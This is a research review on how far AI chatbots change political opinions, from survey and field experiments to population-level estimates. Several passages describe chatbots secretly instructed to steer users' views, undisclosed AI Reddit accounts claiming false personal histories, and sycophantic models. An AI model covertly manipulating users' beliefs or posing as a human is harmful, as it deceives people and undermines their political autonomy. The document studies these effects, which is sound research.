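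The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Compared with the control group, participants gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to professional canvassers. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than ratings, although £1 is a small stake.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign advertising. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for the tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for the chatbots. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used a result from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. The adjusted estimate for the video was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The typical conversation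 included more than 600 words from the chatbot, so it took far more time than the advertisement, and a campaign can show a video to people who would never start such a conversation.

Of the models in the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). These averages are very uncertain because the effects varied so much between issues and between sides. The estimates for the minimum wage alone were more precise, and Claude's effect there was 6 points larger than Grok's. Newer models have since replaced all four. Chen and colleagues found only one conversation in the second experiment in which a model refused to persuade, and it discussed both sides instead.

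### How much is left later

Chen and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversation. In the 2025 *Science* trials, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In the *Nature* study, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a referee's summary.

In the longest follow-up, from the 2026 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again in September, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI had no detectable lead over the canvassers in new donations about four and a half months after the conversation.

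An effect that fades can still change how someone votes if the conversation happens the night before. For a conversation ten months earlier, the 1.9 points would be the better estimate of the effect. People who use a chatbot every week might also hear the same argument again before the first effect wears off. None of these trials shows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

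### Influence without an instruction to persuade

The trials described so far tested chatbots that were told to persuade. The rent chatbot's slant was an accident of training, so experiments on ordinary or subtly slanted answers are more relevant to it, but there are fewer of them and most are smaller.

*AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) describes an experiment in which people read summaries of historical events that popular chatbots had written in reply to simple queries. The summaries influenced readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade anyone. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happened even when the questions were neutral and the answers factually accurate. This case resembles the rent chatbot, whose answers are also accurate.

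Hewitt and colleagues also did not instruct their models to persuade, but their control group talked about travel. To isolate the effect of a model's slant, they would have needed a comparison group that talked to a balanced chatbot.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 people to decide whether to change US defence spending while talking to either a neutral chatbot or one of two that framed the issue in terms of particular values. People who talked to a value-framed chatbot changed their budgets significantly more than those who talked to the neutral one. The researchers controlled the content, so the framing probably caused the difference, though the result covers only this one policy.

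Researchers at the University of Washington used a much stronger slant. They recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. They gave biased versions of ChatGPT instructions hidden from participants, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat", according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*. The chatbots significantly influenced participants' opinions, but the researchers deliberately chose obscure topics on which few people hold firm views, such as the Lacey Act of 1900. A slight tendency to put one side first would probably have a smaller effect on opinions about a subject in the news.

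Small trials are a poor way to look for such an effect. With 100 people in each group, even the efficient design described above would usually miss a shift in rent ratings of less than about three points. When a small trial does find a significant effect, the estimate is often too high, because only unusually large estimates reach significance in a trial that size.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot to change people's moral judgements without their knowledge. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and were 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings of other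 scenarios, which participants had not discussed in moral terms, barely changed.

One weakness of this design is that people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has talked to them. This tendency, called regression to the mean, would push ratings in the same direction as the chatbot. The comparison scenarios would not reveal it, because their average mixes high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out, but choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have been a stronger design. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the influence, though asking them directly would have given better evidence.

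Evidence is mixed on whether warning people about a model's bias makes it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes a trial with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus among economists on an economic topic. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the consensus view, and was less persuasive when they had first read that its training data favoured the other party's sources. However, Teng and colleagues cite research in which slanted AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after an explicit warning. Perhaps people resist an argument more readily than a suggested sentence that they adopt as their own, but these two results are not enough to establish that.

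Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could push supporters and opponents further apart without changing the average opinion. To detect this, researchers would have to analyse the two groups separately and compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Kim and colleagues used an agreeable chatbot only as their baseline, so its own effect remains unknown.

### Would the results hold outside a survey?

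The researchers paid their participants. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people in the 2025 trials could have left after two exchanges and kept their fee, yet stayed for seven on average. This shows that they were engaged once they had begun, but they might not have begun without the money. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether people will voluntarily sustain demanding political discussions with an AI. They also say the typical conversation in the 2026 trials, which took 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Experiments in ordinary life, including one that lasted eight weeks, are a better test of this.

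Participants also did not choose their topics. The 2025 trials address this best, because a result averaged over 707 issues cannot depend on a few convenient ones, whereas Chen and colleagues used only two. But people who choose to ask a chatbot about rents still differ from people assigned to discuss them. Those who choose the topic may be undecided and easy to sway, or they may know the subject well and resist, so it is hard to say in advance whether the estimate would rise or fall.

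In the *Nature* study's peer-review file, a referee suggested that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments. In defence of their 2025 sample, Hackenburg and colleagues report that weighting it to match the UK population by age, sex and education made little difference. They also cite earlier research in which effects among online workers correlated strongly with effects in nationally representative samples. But weighting can correct only for characteristics that researchers have measured, and openness to chatbots was not one of the three. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation supports the relative size of effects more than their absolute size. It is good evidence that one kind of prompt works better than another, but a law that forbids shifts of more than one point would depend on the absolute size.

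Dropout can also make a chatbot look more persuasive than it is, if people who dislike it leave early. In the 2025 trials, at most 3.5% of participants left after being assigned to a group, and the main results held when the researchers assumed that none of those who left had changed their minds. Dropout was somewhat higher in the 2026 trials, but the AI was still more persuasive than humans under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people.

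Participants can often guess the purpose of the experiment because they rate a policy, hear a chatbot argue about it, and then see the same question again. Some may change their answer to be helpful. Nature Asia notes that participants in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them. That knowledge could also have made them wary.

Hackenburg and colleagues reply that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people saying what researchers want to hear. This is a good defence of the 1.9 points that remained in the 2026 trials, but a weaker one of the other 11, which could have been real changes of mind that faded, politeness that participants didn't repeat later, or some of each. Politeness is less likely to explain the AI's lead over human persuaders, because people in both groups faced the same questions and had the same reasons to be polite.

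### What a regulator could use

The trials show that a chatbot can change political opinions in a short conversation when someone instructs it to. Different teams have found this in several countries and with dozens of models. The evidence suggests that chatbots can also change opinions when nobody intends it, but that evidence covers few topics and is little help to a regulator trying to estimate the effect of a mild slant.

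A regulator could find out how much one conversation with a particular product changes people's minds. The rent chatbot's provider could supply a balanced version, and researchers could randomly assign about 1,900 people to each version. They would need the company's cooperation, because outsiders may not be able to remove a slant without changing the chatbot in other ways. They would also need to repeat the trial after major updates, given the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o.

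Such a trial would measure the effect only among people who had the conversation, and the result would depend on when they were surveyed again. If a law forbade shifts of more than three points, the AI in the 2026 trials would have broken the limit on the first day, with a shift of 12.9 points, and probably complied by the follow-up, with a shift of 1.9. Lawmakers would have to specify when to measure the shift and whether the limit applied to mean agreement or to the share of people holding a view.

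The trials can show that one model shifts people's opinions more than another, but not that either caused a fall in national support for the rent cap, which is the causal question that matters after an election.

These experiments provide useful evidence about how serious the harm is, but they don't settle the question. In the 2026 trials, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false, which suggests that people can't reliably protect themselves from a persuasive and inaccurate chatbot. However, one of the *Nature* referees thought readers might find polite and fairly accurate chatbots mildly reassuring, given the flaws of cable news and social media. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise argue that the effect on society depends on what the chatbots replace. An hour with a slanted chatbot might be a loss if it replaces reading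 a careful newspaper, but a gain if it replaces an hour of attack advertisements.

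## What happens when people use chatbots in ordinary life?

In a field experiment, people use a system in ordinary life for days or weeks, and a computer randomly assigns each person a version of it. They ask for recipes and help with emails, and perhaps one evening they ask whether a rent cap would lower their own rent. This makes a field experiment a better guide to the rent chatbot's effects than a survey experiment, where people are paid to debate rent policy for ten minutes. But field experiments are slower and more expensive, and few researchers have run one on political opinion.

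### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The most direct test is a November 2026 study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. It was secretly instructed to argue against each person's initial view on a particular economic policy whenever that policy came up naturally. The second group, the control, used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

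Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. These effects were equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people holding a view on a yes-or-no question about the policy. On the rent scale, which has an SD of 25 points, they would shift mean agreement by about 0.9 and 9 points. The 9-point shift is close to the 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 survey experiments, so Kalla's open conversation seems to have been fairly typical. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

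Kalla's abstract gives no confidence interval for the smaller effect. If the three groups were equal in size, the interval would be about ±0.09 SD, or about ±0.04 SD if people's first and final answers correlated at 0.9. The true effect could therefore be zero or more than twice the estimate. The abstract also omits which policy and model Kalla used, how many people dropped out, how soon after the open conversation participants answered the final questions, and how often the policy came up.

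### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

How often the policy came up matters most for interpreting the result. The 0.034 SD is an average over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy. If those people were unaffected, then

average effect = share who discussed the policy × effect on those who did.

If one person in ten discussed the topic, the effect on that person would be 0.34 SD, almost as large as that of the open conversation. If everyone discussed it, the effect on each person would be only 0.034 SD, and covert persuasion would be weak even when the topic came up.

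People probably had little reason to bring up a particular economic policy with a chatbot. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classification of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up about 77% of use. Some information-seeking is political, but only a small part would concern any one policy.

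The two readings have different consequences for a regulator. If covert persuasion is weak even in conversations about the policy, a mild slant in the rent chatbot probably matters little to anyone. If it is strong but rare, the opinions of the 2 million people who ask about rents could change considerably, although the average change across all 20 million users would look negligible.

Another possible explanation is that people respond differently when they know a chatbot's aim. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of dialogues about conspiracy beliefs, makes this less likely. A chatbot that was not instructed to persuade, but could offer relevant facts and counterarguments, lowered belief by 11.6 points. When users knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, belief fell by 9.1 points. Neither result differed detectably from the standard version's, though differences of four or five points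 remain possible. Roughly halving the length of the conversation made no detectable difference either. But all these participants discussed the belief in question, which Kalla's covert group may rarely have done. People may also defend a view on economic policy differently from a conspiracy belief.

Timing could widen the gap further. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so if the final survey followed soon afterwards, the conversation's effect had little time to fade. Some of the covert chatbot's arguments would have been weeks old by then. In the survey experiments, more than half of the initial effect had usually disappeared within about a month. Politeness towards the researchers may also have added to the open conversation's effect.

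### What one trial leaves open

Kalla's control group used an unmodified chatbot, so the trial isolates the effect of the hidden instructions but does not measure the influence of ordinary chatbot use. If the unmodified chatbot already leaned one way on the policy, participants in every condition were exposed to that lean, and comparing the conditions would not reveal its effect.

The hidden instructions also differ from an accidental slant like the rent chatbot's, which pushes everyone the same way. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. The rent chatbot might harden the views of people who already oppose the cap, an effect that Kalla's design could not detect.

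Results for one economic policy cannot be assumed to hold for all political questions. People might change their views more on an obscure regulation and less on a presidential candidate, as they seem to in survey experiments. The trial's main results also cover only attitudes to the policy, so they don't show whether weeks of covert argument would change trust in the courts or hostility between parties.

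Eight weeks is long for an experiment but short compared with years of daily use, and it matters which weeks are studied. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that politics became more common in conversations with AI when news organisations called the 2024 US election, even outside the United States. A covert chatbot would have more opportunities to influence users in such a week than in a quiet month. People may also trust an assistant that remembers them more than one supplied by a researcher. Memory can shape what a chatbot tells people about politics, so CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) audited answers in 160 users' own accounts.

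Kalla also did not test covert steering at the moment someone makes a choice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, with 2,012 people who picked a book from a large catalogue using either a search engine or a chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a book has already given it their attention and is about to act. The same is true of someone who asks it on polling day which candidate to choose. We can learn little about that person from an average over eight weeks of recipes and emails.

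### Taking the chatbot away

Zhao and colleagues' experiment comes closer to measuring the effects of ordinary use, though it did not examine political effects. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of common assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

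During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more among people who gave up AI for fourteen days than among those who gave it up for one. The fourteen-day group also reported meeting more people in person. Some of them had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the effect did not depend on people treating it as a companion.

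The same design could measure political effects by asking people about rent caps, feelings about political parties and trust before and after. It would compare using a chatbot with not using one, which Kalla's study did not do. But Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, about nine times Kalla's covert effect, so a political version would need far more people.

Even in this well-run trial, one in five participants did not complete the survey at the end of the two weeks. In the fourteen-day group, 85.9% completed it, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, possibly because the fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the missing answers, and an alternative analysis gave similar results, though unmeasured differences may remain. Of those who stayed in the fourteen-day group, 81% fully complied.

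Long trials also depend on who is willing to take part, as Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-term Measurements*. Everyone in Zhao and colleagues' study was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who depend on it heavily might have refused.

### Experiments on social media feeds

Larger field experiments on social media show how hard it is to find political effects even when a company cooperates. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. For three months, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues showed users the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). People spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarization did not change detectably. Nyhan, Settle and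 colleagues cut the content people saw from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable change in attitudes (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

The comparison group in such an experiment can change while the experiment runs. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The study of newest-first feeds therefore compared them with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily altered. A chatbot trial would have the same problem if the provider updated its model during the trial.

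Later experiments did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X without the company's help (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). For ten days during the 2024 campaign, it showed some users fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, and others more. Warmth towards the opposing party, measured on a 100-point thermometer, rose by about two points among users shown fewer of these posts and fell by about two points among those shown more. The results may differ from those of the Meta studies because the extension targeted hostile posts, while the Meta studies changed the whole feed or its sources.

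In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had used the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on made some political opinions more conservative. Turning it off for people who already had it made no comparable difference. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after it was turned off.

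Because of this asymmetry, taking a chatbot away may not reveal the influence it has already had. If the rent chatbot persuaded people last year and they have since absorbed its arguments, two weeks without it might change nothing. Researchers would correctly find that stopping has no effect, but a regulator would be wrong to conclude that starting had no effect.

In feed experiments, the treatment also reaches nearly everyone in the group, because a feed shows people political posts they did not ask for. Chatbot researchers lack this advantage because users usually see political content only if they ask for it.

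### The limits of covert trials

People can behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, so the most realistic trial would be one that participants didn't know about. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran something close to this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge. They posted AI-written comments from accounts that did not disclose the use of AI. Members who change their minds award the commenter a "delta", which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

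The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) explained that malicious actors could use generative AI to manipulate public opinion at great scale. The researchers wanted to know how persuasive the technology would be outside a laboratory. When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, members objected that they had not agreed to be test subjects. Some of the AI accounts had claimed personal histories, including that of a trauma counsellor. The researchers ultimately did not publish the study.

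They had reported success rates several times those of human commenters. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the humans were not randomly assigned to posts, and users can award a delta for a small concession as well as for a change of mind. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed it for tactics such as claims to an identity or to authority. The archive can show how the accounts tried to persuade people, but not how much anyone's view changed.

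The argument for such trials is that if companies or foreign governments are already influencing people covertly, the public has an interest in knowing how well it works, and a study that warns its subjects may not show this. But the members of r/ChangeMyView had come to argue with people. The experiment gave them no choice about taking part, and it gave them a reason to distrust later strangers on the forum. It may therefore have caused a small diffuse harm of the kind researchers want to measure.

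Researchers often compromise by obtaining general consent in advance and explaining the details afterwards. Participants agree to use a chatbot that may have been altered, without learning how. Some people will decline and some participants will become suspicious, so the estimate will be less realistic than one from a fully covert study. Regulators would probably have to accept that loss, since a public authority could hardly order a study that secretly tries to change its own citizens' political views.

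### Natural experiments

Sometimes an event changes who can use a chatbot, or how it behaves, for reasons unrelated to politics. Researchers can treat such an event as a natural experiment and compare the people it affected with people it did not.

Suppose a privacy regulator shuts the rent chatbot down for a month, while a neighbouring country with a similar debate keeps it. Average support for a rent cap goes from 54 to 56 in the country with the ban and from 50 to 51 next door. Simply comparing 56 with 51 would be misleading, because the countries differed before the ban. Researchers instead compare the changes:

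(56 − 54) − (51 − 50) = 1.

This method, called difference-in-differences, attributes one point of the rise to the loss of the chatbot, on the assumption that support would otherwise have risen equally in both countries. Nobody can observe whether that is true, so researchers usually check whether support moved in parallel for some time before the ban. If it did, the assumption is more plausible but still unproven.

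Other events call for other comparisons.

| Event | Comparison | Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National ban | Changes in the country with the ban and in a similar one | Opinion would otherwise have moved in parallel | People get round the ban, or news affects only one country |
| Outage | Users' answers during the outage and at similar times | The timing is unrelated to politics | People switch to a rival, or the outage is too short to matter |
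| Staggered launch | Places with access and places still waiting | The order of launch is unrelated to trends in opinion | The company launches first where politics is already changing |
| Sudden model update | Users just before and just after the update | Nothing else that affects opinion changed that day | The company releases the update gradually or changes several features at once |

Italian regulators had ChatGPT blocked from 31 March to 28 April 2023 over privacy concerns. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, treats the ban as a natural experiment because the regulators were enforcing privacy law, not responding to the economy. The same reasoning would apply to a study of political opinion. But people found ways around the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* compares over 8,000 professional programmers in Italy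 and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing censorship rose.

Bertomeu and colleagues studied markets, and the other study measured coding. A study of the ban's political effects would have needed to survey the same people repeatedly, both in Italy and elsewhere, starting before anyone knew the ban was coming. It would also have needed to identify ChatGPT's users, who were a much smaller part of the population in early 2023 than they are now. Otherwise, including non-users would have made any average effect too small for a national survey to detect.

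Better records made it possible to study the effects of a different ban, the European Union's 2022 ban on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. In *Censorship in Democracy*, Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026) analysed 677,780 tweets by 146,633 users in seven European countries. They compared users with and without links to the banned outlets, both inside and outside the EU. Including users outside the EU helped separate the ban's effect from that of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had just changed what everyone was posting. Pro-Russia output fell by 21.7% among the connected users in the EU. Researchers could see those connections on Twitter, but outside researchers cannot see who uses a chatbot or what they discuss with it. The study also measured people's posts rather than their beliefs, which may have changed less.

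The petition website Change.org staggered the launch of its AI writing tool, giving users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used Australia as the comparison and found that the tool changed the petitions but not how they fared. A visible change in text therefore need not change what happens next. Petitioning is a political activity, but the study did not measure anyone's opinion.

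The launch of ChatGPT is the closest thing to a natural experiment on chatbots and polarization. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. ChatGPT appeared everywhere at about the same time, so they had no country without it to use as a comparison and used the previous year instead. They measured how the discussion changed between September–November 2022 and the following three months, then compared that with the change over the same months a year earlier.

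Wang and colleagues scored each comment's political slant by checking whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. After the launch, liberal authors' comments became more liberal and conservative authors' comments more conservative. The average shift would move a typical author on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became less toxic and hostile. The researchers attribute the growing divide to sycophancy. Comments that people wrote with AI tended to echo the post they were answering, and users mostly replied to people on their own side.

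The comparison with the previous year is imperfect because the United States held midterm elections in November 2022 but not in November 2021. Political talk might therefore have changed differently over the two winters even without ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues ran several tests that they say make this explanation unlikely.

A less obvious problem is that the researchers classified people as liberal or conservative from comments posted between June and the end of November 2021, a period that includes the first half of their comparison year. Suppose a moderate happened to use several Democratic phrases that autumn, scored −0.02 on a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), and was therefore classed as liberal. That winter the score would probably drift back towards 0, a change of +0.02. A year later it might be 0 both before and after ChatGPT's launch, a change of 0. The difference-in-differences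 would be 0 − 0.02 = −0.02, and the moderate would seem to have become more liberal because of ChatGPT.

This is regression to the mean, and it would produce false polarization on both sides. The effect would be strongest among people who comment rarely, because a few comments give a noisy score. Wang and colleagues found that the polarization was concentrated among less active users. They attribute this to those users' greater reliance on AI, which is also possible. Classifying everyone from comments posted before September 2021 would help separate the two explanations.

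The evidence that AI wrote the comments is weak as well. The detection software gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, although three-quarters of the months studied came before ChatGPT existed. Random mistakes would average out over millions of comments, as Wang and colleagues argue, but the software seems to have erred mostly in one direction. Even if ChatGPT did sharpen the wording of comments, the people who posted them may not have held sharper views.

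Sudden updates may be the most promising of these events for a regulator, because they change how a chatbot behaves without changing access to it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. If researchers had already been surveying the same users every week, they could have tested whether flattery pushes political opponents apart, though a few days may be too short to show an effect. A regulator could pay for such a survey to begin before the next update, but the company would have to disclose when each user received the update.

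### Do the 2026 midterms show that AI persuasion doesn't work?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for the influence of AI in the US midterms of November 2026 and found none, which may seem surprising if chatbots can beat champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

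The polling error is weak evidence because polls can miss for many reasons. Pollsters may reach too few supporters of one party or misjudge who will vote. Suppose the advertisements moved the margin half a point towards Republicans, while polling mistakes understated the Democrats' margin by 4.5 points. The polls would miss by four points, as they would if the advertisements did nothing and the polling mistakes came to four points. Researchers therefore couldn't use the polling error to detect an effect as small as the one Kalla found for covert persuasion.

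Effective advertisements would not necessarily cause a polling error. If an advertisement changed someone's mind in September, polls in October would already include the effect. Persuasion would cause an error only if it happened after the last polls or among people whom pollsters missed.

Spending is no better a guide to persuasion, because parties often spend most where they expect a close race or fear losing. A party that spends heavily and loses badly might have lost by even more without the spending. The $187 million also paid for advertisements that campaigns made with AI. Even if those advertisements failed, that would be little evidence about the long chatbot conversations that were so persuasive in survey experiments.

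These objections apply equally to anyone trying to prove the opposite. If Republicans had beaten their polls by four points, that would not have shown that AI persuaded anyone.

Tadepalli's evidence about attention is stronger. Some campaigns used chatbots to text with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. Shorter conversations could still have an effect, since the survey experiments produced theirs in about ten minutes, but even 1,700 people is a small audience.

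Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes the same point more generally, arguing that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is modest given that AI makes the conversation itself almost free.

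Tadepalli also points to covert foreign campaigns that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. This suggests they reached few readers, but the report covered only operations OpenAI had caught, and more skilful ones may be harder to catch.

A campaign could produce much better evidence by randomly choosing which voters receive AI texts and surveying both groups afterwards. In the United States, it could also check public records to see who voted, though not whom they voted for. This would measure how much campaigns can influence the voters they contact. The rent chatbot's influence would need a separate test, because no campaign runs it and its users start the conversation themselves.

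## How are small individual effects added up across a population?

Experiments measure a chatbot's effect on the people who talk to it. To estimate its effect on a country, researchers also need to know how many people have such a conversation, how often it contains the slant, and how much of the effect is left when it matters. They can multiply these quantities in a chain:

national shift = share of people reached × share of those who meet slanted content × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts − opposing influence.

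Of the country's 50 million adults, 2 million (4%) ask the rent chatbot about the cap. It opens with the case against the cap in 55% of its answers, compared with 50% for a balanced chatbot, so the slant changes the answer for only one asker in twenty. Suppose that reading the case against the cap first, instead of second, turns 4 people in 100 against it. The cap then loses 2,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 4,000 supporters, or 0.008% of adults. If half of them support the cap again by polling day, the loss falls to 2,000, and a rival chatbot with the opposite slant could offset that too.

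The slant would lower support among all askers by one percentage point only if the order of the arguments swayed 20 readers in 100. In Kalla's field experiment, it took an open debate with a persuasive chatbot to sway that share of people.

### A national estimate for the United States

According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a late-September poll of 2,140 US adults, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the November ballot. Kalla supplies a low and a high effect: 1 percentage point from eight weeks of covert persuasion and 21 points from one open conversation. Both are changes in the share of people holding a view. Multiplying them by the reach gives

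0.21 × 1 = 0.21 points and 0.21 × 21 = 4.4 points.

The lower figure would change the outcome only in an extremely close race, while the higher one could change the outcome of many races. Both figures are based on the assumptions that everyone reached saw slanted content, that the effect did not fade, and that nobody tried to persuade them the other way. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

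| Assumptions so far | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 21% of adults reached, all meet the slant, nothing fades | 0.21 points | 4.4 points |
| Only half of those reached meet the slant | 0.11 points | 2.2 points |
| 40% of the effect is left on polling day | 0.04 points | 0.9 points |
| An opposing slant cancels a quarter of the rest | 0.03 points | 0.7 points |

The 40% is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found a month after conversations with GPT-4o. The half and the quarter are guesses, because no public data show what share of political answers lean in a particular direction.

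The true figure could be lower still. Some of the 21% only planned to use AI and may not have done so, and the poll's margin of error of 2.9 points means the share could be from 18% to 24%. Only 10% had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for, and using that figure instead would halve both estimates. Kalla's covert chatbot also argued against whatever each participant believed, so it could potentially change anyone's mind. A chatbot that always argues for the same position can convert only people who disagree with it, so if half the public already agrees, both estimates halve again. Kalla also measured opinions on an economic policy, which people probably change more easily than their vote.

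The chain also assumes that the people reached are as persuadable as everyone else. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) suggests they are not, since only 9% of people undecided about the congressional vote said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans. Suppose undecided people make up a tenth of the public, and using a chatbot would shift them by 10 points and everyone else by 1. If chatbots reach 9% of the undecided and 16% of the rest, the national shift is 0.23 points. Multiplying the average reach by the average effect gives 0.29, which is about a quarter too high.

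Other errors make the estimate too low. Kalla's 1-point effect is an average that already includes people who never raised the policy with the covert chatbot, so the right multiplier is the share of adults who use such a chatbot for anything. Multiplying by the smaller share who ask about politics reduces the estimate a second time for the people who don't ask. If 60% of adults used a chatbot with the same hidden instructions, the low estimate would be 0.6 points instead of 0.2.

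The 21% figure may also be too narrow, since it covers only candidates and ballot issues in one election. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. That leaves up to 44% who did, which would double the high estimate to about 9 points. But every one of those people would have to have an open debate with a chatbot about the same policy, with all the chatbots on the same side, and it is hard to see how that could happen. For the 2026 midterms, the low estimate is much more plausible.

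An estimate made by multiplying several quantities is rough, because their errors multiply too. If each of four quantities could be half or double its estimate, the product could be wrong by as much as a factor of 16. If the errors are independent, they would partly cancel, and the likely error would be about a factor of four in either direction.

### Repeated conversations

The chain treats persuasion as a single event, but many people use a chatbot every day. Suppose each conversation shifts a person by e points and a fraction r of the total survives until the next one. After many conversations, the shift settles at

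e + er + er² + … = e / (1 − r).

If 40% of a conversation's effect remains after a month, one conversation a month eventually produces 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation, and one a week produces about five times. A slant that looks harmless in a one-off trial could therefore have about five times the effect on people who use the model weekly.

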